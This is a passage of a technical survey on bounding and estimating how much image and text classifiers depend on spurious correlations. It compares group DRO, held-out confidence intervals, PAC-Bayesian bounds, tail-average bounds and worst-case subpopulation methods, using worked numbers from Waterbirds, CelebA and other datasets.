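CSV(f) ≤ CSV_est(f) + O( log(1/δ) / √n )

for every model f that the network can represent. The O hides factors that do not depend on n or δ. Quadrupling the sample halves the error term.

The proof begins with a single group and a model that does not depend on the sample. If the loss lies between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

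| L̂(k, z) − r(k, z) | ≤ M √( ln(2/δ) / (2 n_kz) )

The gap for a class is a difference between two group averages, so its error is at most the sum of their errors. The smaller group usually contributes most of that sum.

The theorem nevertheless gives a rate in terms of n, the size of the whole sample. This is possible only if no group's share of its class shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Yi and colleagues print this condition as inf n_kz/n_k = O(1), which requires only that the shares stay below some constant and so always holds, since no share can exceed 1. Their proof uses the condition they must have meant, that every share is at least some fixed α > 0. The error term then contains a factor of 1/√α. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on land, so α is about 0.05 and the factor is about 4.5.

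When the shares have no lower limit, Yi and colleagues give the rate as 1/√(min n_kz), where min n_kz is the size of the smallest group. This version is more informative in practice because a million more photographs of waterbirds on water would make n much larger without improving the estimate for waterbirds on land.

### The hidden factor

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a trained network and its own training examples, because the network was trained to do well on them. The proof therefore makes the inequality hold for all possible networks at once. It uses a finite set of networks such that every possible network is very close to one in the set. The smallest size such a set can have is called the covering number, N. Requiring the inequality to hold for all N networks adds ln N to the logarithm under the square root.

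For a network with d parameters in a bounded range, N grows exponentially with d, so ln N is roughly proportional to d. Its square root gives the factor of about √d that Yi and colleagues mention after the theorem. That factor is of the correct order, but the last line of their proof prints N where ln N should be, which would make the error term grow exponentially with d.

Even with the correct factor, the guarantee is uninformative for a large network. Yi and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 24 million parameters, on the 4,795 training examples of Waterbirds. Ignoring constants, √(d/n) is about 71. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a limit this large does not rule out any error rate. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 would take 2.4 billion examples.

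The theorem shows that the estimate converges as the amount of data grows, but it does not justify computing CSV from a modern network's training examples. A gap that is absent from the network's losses on the examples it has fitted can appear in its losses on new photographs from the training distribution.

### Group DRO and the vanishing gap

Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this difference matters in 2019 by testing group DRO on large networks. To minimize the worst group's training loss, their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example from one group and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the network by a step proportional to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for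 the same number of passes through the data. They prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which it isn't for neural networks.

The networks that did badly on the worst test groups after ordinary training had an error rate of at most 0.1% in every training group. A CSV computed from their training examples would therefore have been at most 0.001 on each data set.

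The same mistake would mislead the developer of the bird classifier. If the classifier had fitted all its training photographs, its estimated CSV would be zero. The developer would add the held-out error of 0.045 and conclude that the error after a correlation shift could be at most 0.045, when the actual worst case is 0.33.

Group DRO has the same weakness, because once a network fits every training example, all the group losses are close to zero and neither objective has much left to improve. On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings had the same worst-group test accuracy as ordinary training, and on MultiNLI it gained 0.7 percentage points. It gained more on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%, although Sagawa and colleagues summarize the results as showing no improvement.

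They then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. For Waterbirds, they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Setting and data set | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
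| Standard, CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard, MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty, Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty, CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping, Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping, CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping, MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With these restrictions, training accuracy predicts test accuracy much better. Ordinary training now performs badly on the worst group even in the training data, so the dependence is visible there. Group DRO can then reduce this error, and most of the improvement carries over to new examples.

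The agreement is still too loose for a training gap to serve as a bound. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy was 14.4 points lower on test data than on training data with ordinary training, and 12.9 points lower with group DRO. In the group DRO model, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group but only 1.0 for the largest. The effect of regularization also varies. For the language model BERT on MultiNLI, a stronger penalty gave similar or worse results, and only early stopping helped.

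Sagawa and colleagues allowed for larger drops in small groups by adding C/√n_g to the training loss of each group g, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant tuned on validation data. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The term shrinks with group size at the same rate as the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, but it is not a guaranteed bound because C is tuned.

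They also compared group DRO with sampling each group equally often, after tuning both methods. Equal sampling was slightly worse on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and much worse on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%). Sampling groups equally often does not make their losses equal, and on MultiNLI it fitted the rare group at the expense of others.

### The same pattern with eight examples

Delzer and Bender (2026) studied the problem with far less data in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each minority group, and their validation sets had 200, with two in each minority group. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, from scratch and kept the version with the highest average validation accuracy.

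The tasks, with the attribute for each in parentheses, were to recognize a bright square (background brightness), a smile (opacity of an added watermark), blond hair (gender), cancer in tissue (hospital of origin) and the maturity of ovarian follicles (follicle size). In the symmetric versions, 98% of each class has its usual attribute value, while in the asymmetric versions this is true of only one class and the other is split evenly between the attribute values. The follicle data kept their natural composition, with 93 training images in the smallest group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column is for the same network after further training with group DRO.

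| Data set | Training | Validation | Test | Test after group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 12.5 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 42.7 |
| Blond, symmetric | 100.0 | 50.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 100.0 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 43.0 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 100.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 53.9 |
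| Tissue, asymmetric | 100.0 | 0.5 | 42.1 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 89.4% average, 49.4 worst | 54.2 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

Seven of the nine networks classified every training image correctly, yet their worst-group test accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. For the two networks that did not fit their training data perfectly, worst-group accuracy in training was much closer to that on test data, at 12.5% and 7.3% for smiling, and 49.4% and 48.1% for follicles. This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found when they used regularization to prevent a perfect fit.

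The validation figure of 0.5% for tissue must be a misprint, since no group in that validation set is large enough to produce it. The intended figure is probably 50%, or one correct answer out of two.

### How many held-out examples are enough

A developer can avoid the factor of √d by estimating CSV on examples that were not used to train or choose the model. The model does not depend on those examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to each group. The developer needs to know the backgrounds of only the held-out photographs.

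For four groups to have a joint confidence of 95%, each interval can have a failure probability of at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125. With a loss that counts errors, the half-width of each interval is

√( ln(2/0.0125) / (2 n_g) ) = √( 5.075 / (2 n_g) )

*Mind the GAP* (2024) gives group counts for the standard splits of Waterbirds and CelebA, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses the same training and validation counts. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, each class is divided evenly between land and water backgrounds. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) instead uses a validation set of the same size that keeps the training correlation, so it has only 13 waterbirds on land.

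| Examples in the group | Where a group of this size occurs | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Validation minority groups of Delzer and Bender | More than 1 |
| 13 | Waterbirds validation set with the training correlation | 0.44 |
| 56 | Waterbirds training set | 0.21 |
| 133 | Standard Waterbirds validation set | 0.14 |
| 182 | CelebA validation set (blond men) | 0.12 |
| 642 | Waterbirds test set | 0.06 |
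| 1,387 | CelebA training set (blond men) | 0.04 |

The intervals for 56 and 1,387 examples apply to new groups of those sizes, not to the training examples. The total number of examples has little effect on the width of a group's interval. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 photographs, but the interval for blond men still extends 0.12 on each side of the estimate.

For the 1,000 photographs of the invented example, the half-width is 0.32 in each group of 25 and 0.07 in each group of 475. The gap in each class is therefore uncertain by 0.39, and so is CSV. The resulting estimate of 0.29 ± 0.39 does not exclude zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives wide intervals because it uses only the range of the loss. A normal approximation would give about ±0.25 for the waterbirds on land, which is enough to establish a gap in that class but not to measure it well.

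Choosing the photographs better reduces the uncertainty more than using a sharper inequality. Since CSV does not depend on how common each background is within a class, the developer can hold out 250 photographs from each group instead of a random 1,000. Every half-width is then 0.10, and the uncertainty in CSV falls from 0.39 to 0.20. If the classes are not equally common, the developer has to get their frequencies from another source.

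A half-width of 0.05 requires about 1,015 examples in each group. If the rarest group makes up 2.5% of the data, a random sample would need about 40,600 photographs to include that many of its members.

To estimate the exact worst case instead of CSV, the developer takes the upper end of each group's interval, chooses the highest in each class and averages over the classes. The result is 0.38 with the group sizes of the Waterbirds test set and the invented error rates. Using CSV gives about 0.44, which is higher because it also includes the uncertainty about the groups with the lowest losses.

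### Choosing a model on the same examples

Held-out examples give wider intervals when a developer also uses them to choose a model. With 100 candidates, the intervals must hold for all of them, which replaces ln 160 with ln 16,000 and increases the half-width for 133 examples from 0.14 to 0.19. This is the covering argument on a small scale. The half-width depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so the intervals remain usable when choosing among 100 models but not when choosing among all the settings of 24 million parameters.

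If a validation group has only two examples, a model that is right 30% of the time has a 9% chance of getting both right, so a search over many settings is likely to find some that look perfect by luck. Delzer and Bender chose settings by average group accuracy on their validation sets, and some of their results are hard to explain without such luck. On the symmetric smiling data, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels but 40.8% with labels from an automatic method. Yet only 20% of the images that this method assigned to one minority group belonged there, and only 58% of those it assigned to the other. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation groups.

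Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of Delzer and Bender's nine data sets, and it did not depend on those groups. The method edits an image until the classifier's answer changes, and then a teacher, either a human expert or another model, judges whether the correct class has changed too. Delzer and Bender chose when to stop training by how often the teacher agreed with the classifier. However, their teacher was trained on balanced data, so the method had information that group DRO did not.

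### Why noise makes the gap look larger

The plug-in estimator tends to be too high on held-out data because it takes the largest difference between noisy group averages. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.20 on both backgrounds within a class, so the true gap is zero. With 56 held-out examples on each background, the two estimated error rates will usually differ, and the estimator always subtracts the lower from the higher, so the estimated gap averages about 0.06. With 1,387 examples on each background, it averages about 0.01.

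The bias grows with the number of attribute values. With ten backgrounds and 56 examples of each, the expected difference between the highest and lowest estimates is about 0.16, even if all ten true error rates are 0.20. Dividing "land" into forest, beach and meadow might therefore raise the estimated CSV even if the classifier's true error rate is the same on all three.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several common summaries of differences between groups have this upward bias. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) notes that, because of it, developers may give up accuracy to remove a difference that is partly noise, and they cannot fairly compare results from different ways of dividing the data into groups.

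For the variance between groups, there is a simple correction, which subtracts the average squared standard error of the K group estimates:

V_corrected = max( 0, V_observed − (1/K) Σ_k σ̂_k² )

With two groups in a class, the correction subtracts both squared standard errors from the squared gap. In the case with 56 examples per background, each standard error is about 0.053. An observed gap of 0.06 gives 0.0036 − 0.0057, which is negative, so the corrected value is set to zero. The correction has little effect on a large gap, such as the invented classifier's 0.39 gap on waterbirds.

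The plug-in estimate can fall below the true gap despite its upward bias. When the true gap is large, the same group has the higher average in almost every sample, so the bias nearly disappears and the estimate is too low about half the time. A developer who wants an upper limit still has to add the half-widths to the estimate.

### Guarantees for data already used in training

A dataset may not have 1,015 examples per group to hold out, as when its smallest group has only 56. PAC-Bayesian bounds give a guarantee for a model using the same data that trained it. They depend on how far training moved the model from a starting point chosen without those data, rather than on the number of parameters. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) extends these bounds to groups.

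Atbir and colleagues bound the highest risk that can result from reweighting the groups when no group's weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/α. If α is the share of the smallest group, all the weight can fall on any one group, so this highest risk is the worst-group risk. The bound starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over models. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, and the developer draws one model h from it. Let D be the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at h, or zero if that logarithm is negative.

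For a loss between 0 and 1, G groups of sizes m_A, and reference weights equal to the group shares, their bound then simplifies to

R_worst(h) ≤ R̂_worst(h) + √( Σ_A [ D + ln(2G√m_A / δ) ] / (2 m_min) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. R̂_worst is the highest average loss in any group of the sample, and m_min is the size of the smallest group. The number of parameters does not appear, but D can be large if training has changed the model a great deal.

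Small groups still make the bound loose. With δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.54 for the group sizes of the Waterbirds training set and 0.12 for those of CelebA, even if D is zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives much smaller values for the smallest groups, 0.21 and 0.04. The PAC-Bayesian term is larger because it sums a contribution from every group and has larger logarithms.

A prior chosen without information about the task usually leads to a very large D, so Atbir and colleagues trained their prior on half of the training data and computed the bound on the other half. This split halves the group sizes, which raises the best possible term to 0.75 for Waterbirds and 0.17 for CelebA. If D were 100, the CelebA term would be 0.56.

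Atbir and colleagues tested the bounds on four small data sets with unequal classes, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. They treated each class as a group, so the experiments did not involve a spurious attribute. The bounds stayed below their trivial maximum unless α was too small. Minimizing the group bound gave better F-scores (which combine precision and recall) than minimizing two bounds that ignored the groups. However, the α with the tightest bound did not give the best F-score, so the bound could not be used to choose α.

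The final training stage used a learning rate of only 10⁻⁸ for ten passes through the second half of the data, which kept the network very close to the prior. Most of the learning therefore took place on the first half, and the second half served almost as a held-out set. This makes the experiments weak evidence that the method would give useful guarantees for a large network that had learned extensively from the same examples.

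The bound also limits only the worst-group risk, not the gap. That is enough to limit the error after a correlation shift, but bounding CSV also requires a lower bound on the smallest group risk in each class. Applying the same theorem to 1 minus the loss gives this lower bound but adds a second error term.

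## Bounds from the worst-scoring part of the data

All of these estimates require the background of each held-out photograph. Suppose the developer of the invented bird classifier has only the labels and the classifier's losses. The developer can still compute an upper bound on CSV if each background accounts for at least a known share c of each class. Within a class, the photographs with a given background cannot have a higher mean loss than the fraction c with the highest losses, or a lower mean loss than the fraction c with the lowest losses.

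### Tail averages

Investors call the mean of the highest fraction c of losses the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a definition that also works when many examples have the same loss. For a tail of size c, it is

CVaR_c(L) = min over η of ( η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / c )

where L is the loss and η is a cutoff. The minimum occurs at the cutoff that separates the highest fraction c from the rest. If many examples have exactly that loss, the formula counts just enough of them to fill the tail.

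Write top(y) for the mean of the highest fraction c of losses in class y, and bottom(y) for the mean of the lowest fraction c. In this notation, the bound of Yi and colleagues is

CSV(f) ≤ Σ_y P(y) [ top(y) − bottom(y) ]

Their proof compares the losses in the tail with those in a group. Let p(v) be the density of losses in the class, and q the cutoff for the tail. The tail then has density t(v) = p(v)/c above q and zero below it. A group with a share of at least c has a density g(v) that nowhere exceeds p(v)/c. So t is at least as large as g above q and at most as large below it, which means that

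(v − q) ( t(v) − g(v) ) ≥ 0

for every loss v. Both densities integrate to 1, so q drops out when we integrate this expression. What remains is the mean of the tail minus the mean of the group, which therefore cannot be negative. The same argument works for the lowest losses.

With three or more groups, this bound is the tightest possible given only the losses and c, because one group might be exactly the worst-scoring fraction c of the data and another exactly the best-scoring fraction c, with the remaining groups in between.

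### The bound for the invented classifier

Yi and colleagues assume that losses vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero. Their formula averages all losses at or above the cutoff, which can give an invalid bound when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Since 98% of landbirds have a loss of 0, the cutoff for the worst 5% is also 0, and the formula averages the whole class. The resulting bound on the gap for landbirds is 0.02, but the true gap is 0.20. Mansouri's definition avoids this by splitting the ties so that only 5% of the class is averaged.

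In the earlier sample of 1,000 held-out photographs, the classifier got 10 of 500 landbirds and 35 of 500 waterbirds wrong. With c = 0.05, each tail contains 25 photographs. The worst 25 landbird photographs are the 10 it got wrong and any 15 it got right, so their mean loss is 0.40. The worst 25 waterbird photographs are all ones it got wrong, so their mean loss is 1.00.

| Class | Mean loss, worst 5% | Mean loss, best 5% | Bound on the gap | True gap |
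|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Waterbirds | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Average (CSV) | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The upper tails also imply that the error under any correlation shift is at most 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.70. The exact worst-case error is 0.33.

The bound is loose because the losses contain no information about backgrounds. When the loss counts errors, the upper tail average is the class's error rate divided by c, capped at 1. A classifier that misclassified a random 5% of each class would have a CSV of zero and a tail bound of 1. The tail bound reflects how unevenly the loss is spread over a class, whatever the reason.

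The share c has to come from outside knowledge, and a value that is too high can make the bound false. The rare backgrounds make up only 5% of each class, so with c = 0.20 the bound on CSV would be 0.225, below the true value. A low value of c makes the bound looser and magnifies sampling error. At c = 0.05, one more mistake among the 500 landbirds raises their error rate by 0.002 but their tail average by 0.04.

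Missing labels cause a separate problem, which Mansouri illustrates with one program that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. Suppose labels are available for a quarter of the population, half of them 0 and half 1. The two programs have identical losses on these cases. If all the missing labels are 0, the average loss in the worst half of the population is 0.25 for the first program and 1 for the second. If they are all 1, the two values swap. More data of the same kind would not show which program is better. The bird developer would have this problem if experts had labelled only the photographs they found easy.

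### The largest minus the smallest loss

Yi and colleagues avoid choosing c by setting it to 1/n_k, where n_k is the number of examples in class k. They reason that, in a large sample, every group's share must be at least this large. Each tail then consists of a single example, and the estimator becomes

CSV_U(f) = Σ_k (n_k / n) [ largest loss in class k − smallest loss in class k ]

The U stands for unobservable attributes. For the invented classifier, each class contains at least one mistake and one correct answer, so the estimate is 1.0, the highest possible value. The estimate would be the same for nearly every imperfect classifier. Collecting more data does not help, because a larger sample can only raise the largest loss or lower the smallest. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the full range of the losses, which may be far above CSV.

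As Yi and colleagues point out, this estimate is never below the one from recorded attributes on the same examples. But it can be below the true CSV, because it too falls to almost zero once a network has fitted its training examples. This makes it of little use as a bound, though it can still be used as a training penalty to discourage very high losses.

### Worst-case subpopulations

A developer who has recorded some variables can also use a tail average to limit the size of the shift, instead of letting the attribute vary freely.

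Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share s of the data. The user chooses the variables V that may define a subpopulation, such as age, region or year. These can be continuous, and there can be many of them. If μ(V) is the expected loss at given values of V, the highest mean loss in any such subpopulation is

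W_s = CVaR_s( μ(V) )

Unlike the tail bound on CSV, this formula averages the losses of examples with the same V before selecting the worst part, so it doesn't count scattered mistakes as a group.

For the invented classifier, let V be the pair of label and background. The worst 5% of the data consists of all the birds on their unusual backgrounds, with an error rate of 0.33. The worst 10% also includes some waterbirds on water and has an error rate of 0.19. Three-quarters of the birds in this 10% are waterbirds, so this family of shifts allows class frequencies to change.

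To cover a changed correlation between background and label, V must include the label. If V is the background alone, a subpopulation can contain more photographs of water, but the proportion of waterbirds among those photographs stays the same. The error rate is 0.032 on land and 0.058 on water, so W_s cannot exceed 0.058, however small s is.

The input to the estimator is a sample that was not used to train the classifier, with a loss and a value of V for each example. Li and colleagues divide it into several parts. They set one part aside and use the others to train a second model, μ_est, that predicts the loss from V. On the part they set aside, they compute

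CVaR_s( μ_est(V) ) + average of (1/s) · [V in the predicted worst part] · ( loss − μ_est(V) )

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They repeat this for each part and average the results. The second term corrects mistakes in the predicted losses. Suppose μ_est gives waterbirds on land an error rate of 0.35 instead of 0.45 but is right about the other groups. At s = 0.05, the first term is then 0.28. Half of the worst part consists of waterbirds on land, whose losses are 0.10 higher than predicted on average, so the second term adds 0.05 and restores the correct 0.33.

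Li and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate is approximately normal and shrinks as 1/√n, even if the error in the predicted losses shrinks more slowly, at a rate just faster than n^(−1/3). This gives approximate confidence intervals for large samples. The theorem requires μ(V) to vary continuously around the cutoff, which excludes simple cases like the four groups of birds. Li and colleagues also prove a bound for finite samples that depends on how well μ_est predicts new losses rather than on its number of parameters. The bound grows in proportion to 1/s.

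They tested the method on satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use. They compared four networks on images taken up to 2013, using the label and details such as location and cloud cover as V, and then checked them on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Network | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
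| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, trained for invariance across environments | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

On the older images, the third network had the lowest average loss, and all four had similar accuracy. CLIP had clearly the lowest worst-case loss, and it then did best on the later images. This is useful evidence for the method, but it comes from only four networks. The guarantee also covers only new mixtures of the old images, and the later images may differ from the old ones in ways that V does not capture.

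### Conditional shifts from one data set

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) lets the user choose immutable variables, whose distribution must stay the same, and mutable variables, whose distribution given the immutable ones may change. The method then finds the worst subsample that contains a share s of the data at every value of the immutable variables.

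If the label is immutable and the background is mutable, the shift is a correlation shift of limited size. For the invented classifier, the worst subsample contains the same share of each class and as many birds on unusual backgrounds as possible.

| Share s of each class | Birds on unusual backgrounds | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.105 |
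| 0.1 | 50% | 0.180 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.330 |

The last row is the exact worst case for unlimited shifts. A developer who is confident that no more than a quarter of either class will have an unusual background can use 0.105 instead.

The estimator needs one fixed test set with the losses and both kinds of variable. It first predicts the expected loss from the immutable and mutable variables together. It then estimates a cutoff η for each value of the immutable variables, such that a share s of the predicted losses lies above it. The terms of the published formula combine into a simple average over the examples:

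average of ( η + (1/s) · [predicted loss ≥ η] · (loss − η) )

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate also shrinks as 1/√n and give confidence intervals, under conditions much like those of Li and colleagues. A mutable variable with only a few values violates the continuity condition, so in that case they add a little random noise to the predicted losses. This introduces a bias that the user can make as small as desired. The variance grows as 1/s², so small subsamples require a lot of data. The estimate may be too low if the model of the losses smooths over a rare region with high losses.

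Li and colleagues dispute the proof, arguing that the method does not correct for errors in η, so its estimates may be biased. Even if the published proof is faulty, small errors in η or in the predicted losses barely affect the formula's result, to a first approximation. If η is slightly too high, the first term rises by that amount and the second falls by the same amount, because a share s of the examples lies above the cutoff. Small errors in the predicted losses only change which examples near the cutoff count as worst, and the expected loss of those examples is close to η, so these errors contribute almost nothing.

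The main experiment used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. The mutable variable was whether a doctor had ordered a particular laboratory test, while demographics and the presence of sepsis were immutable. Subbaswamy and colleagues computed worst cases from 10,000 held-out patients at Hospital A, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. Hospital B had similar patients, but doctors there ordered the test for 23% of them. The worst subsample reaches 23% at a share of s = 0.39. The model's accuracy at Hospital B was close to the estimate for that share and well within the 95% interval.

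The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers needed Hospital B's testing rate to choose the share. The worst case is a lower limit on accuracy. The model's accuracy at another hospital with the same testing rate could be well above that limit, because hospitals have no reason to order tests in the way that is worst for the model.

### An implausible worst case

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) objects that the worst-scoring part of the data can represent a population that would never exist, even when its share of the data looks moderate. In the paper's example, half of all patients have a disease, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A fixed model diagnoses the disease from whether a patient was tested and the test result.

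The worst 20% conditional subpopulation contains a fifth of the healthy patients and a fifth of the sick. Since 27% of the healthy had the test and 27% of the sick did not, the subpopulation can consist entirely of tested healthy patients and untested sick ones. This is the worst case for the model, and it describes a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The same happens for any share below 27%. Even at 50%, doctors would test 54% of the healthy and only 46% of the sick.

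For the birds, a share of 20% puts only a quarter of each class on unusual backgrounds. The same share can produce a modest change in one problem and a complete reversal in another, depending on how common each attribute value was to begin with, so a developer should look at the distribution behind a worst-case figure before relying on it.

### Parametric shifts

Thams and colleagues instead describe a shift with a few parameters. For a variable with two values, they add a number δ to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of one value given other recorded variables. In the laboratory example, a single δ could raise the testing rate for all patients, or the user could allow different values for the sick and the healthy. Several variables can shift at once. The user limits the length of the vector of parameters to at most λ. Without this limit, the worst case would again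 be a hospital that tests only healthy patients.

The input is a sample from the training distribution with the losses, the variables that may shift and the variables on which they depend. One way to estimate the loss after a shift is to reweight the examples, but a few large weights can make the result unstable, and finding the worst shift is a hard optimization problem. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation around the training distribution:

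E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The vector g and the matrix H measure how fast the expected loss changes at δ = 0, and developers can estimate both from the original sample. For a single binary variable A and the same δ for everyone, g is the average covariance between the loss and A, given the variables A depends on. H is the same average covariance, but with A replaced by its squared deviation from its conditional mean. Fast algorithms can find the maximum of the approximation within the limit λ.

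Suppose the log-odds of an unusual background rise by δ in both classes of birds. Then g = 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.01425, where 0.30 is the CSV. This gives H = 0.90 × g ≈ 0.0128.

| δ | Birds on unusual backgrounds | Actual error rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.114 | 0.099 |
| 2.94 | 50% | 0.180 | 0.143 |

The approximation is good for a small shift but too optimistic for a large one. Thams and colleagues prove that, for a shift in a single variable, its error is at most δ²/2 times the largest change in H between no shift and the full shift. At δ = 2 this limit is 0.032, and the actual error is 0.015. A developer would have to know how the losses behave after the shift to compute the limit, so it is more useful for explaining when the method works than for certifying a particular result. It also leaves out the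 sampling error in g and H.

They tested the method on artificial photographs of faces, so they could generate new images after each shift and measure the true accuracy. A network classified gender, and 31 parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occurred. With λ = 2, the shifts that the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and the method predicted 86.3%. Reweighting found weaker shifts, which lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, but it predicted 82.1%. Its search apparently selected shifts for which its estimate was badly wrong.

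The drop of 3.8 points depends on the choice of λ. At λ = 8, the average drop was 23%. The user also has to choose which variables can shift, and Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will be too optimistic if that choice leaves out an important change.

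## Why inputs and labels alone do not reveal the attribute

Every estimate so far has needed outside information about the attribute, such as its value for each photograph, the smallest share that any background can have, or a list of variables that may shift. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the attribute cannot, in general, be discovered from the inputs and labels alone.

### Two explanations for the same data

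One example has a label and two features, each with two possible values. For handwritten digits, the features could be the digit's shape and color. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the data points and color in 85%, and the two features are independent within each class. The data points come in equal numbers from two environments, but nobody recorded each one's environment.

Two processes could have produced these data. In one, shape has a stable relation to the label and color is spurious. In the other, the roles are reversed.

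| Agreement with the label | If shape is stable | If color is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, first environment | 75% | 80% |
| Shape, second environment | 75% | 70% |
| Color, first environment | 80% | 85% |
| Color, second environment | 90% | 85% |
| Both features, pooled data | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Shape only, pooled data | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Color only, pooled data | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Neither feature, pooled data | 3.75% | 3.75% |

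The last four rows describe everything a developer could learn from the pooled data, and they are the same for both processes. Collecting more examples would only make the estimates of these four numbers more precise.

The pooled data therefore do not determine CSV either. Take a classifier that predicts the label from color alone, with an error rate of 0.15. If color is the spurious attribute, the classifier is always right in the groups where color agrees with the label and always wrong in the others, so its CSV is 1 (complete dependence). If shape is the spurious attribute, the error rate is 0.15 for both shapes, so its CSV is 0 (no dependence). Tail averages give a bound that covers both cases, but only by allowing for the worst possible attribute of a given size.

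An algorithm also cannot avoid the problem by learning a mixture of the two features. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of test examples. An algorithm trained only on the pooled data has to produce the same classifier whichever feature is spurious. No rule based on these two features, even a randomized one, is right on more than about 55% of test examples in both cases.

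Lin and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with images. In the usual Colored MNIST data, the label follows the digit's shape with 25% noise, and color is spurious. They built a second data set in which the label follows color with 15% noise, and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature agreed with the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Extra information | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, color stable |
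|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the stable feature alone | Which feature is stable | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | None | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | None | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | True environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

IRM aims to learn a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. EIIL first infers the environments and then trains in the same way. On the usual benchmark, EIIL did slightly better than the method given the true environments. The second data set shows that EIIL has a built-in bias toward shape, which happened to be the right attribute in that benchmark, so its result there does not show that it found the true environments.

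The ambiguity is not special to two binary features. The proof rests on the fact that any joint distribution can be factored in a different order:

P(stable, spurious, Y) = P(spurious) · P(Y | spurious) · P(stable | Y, spurious)

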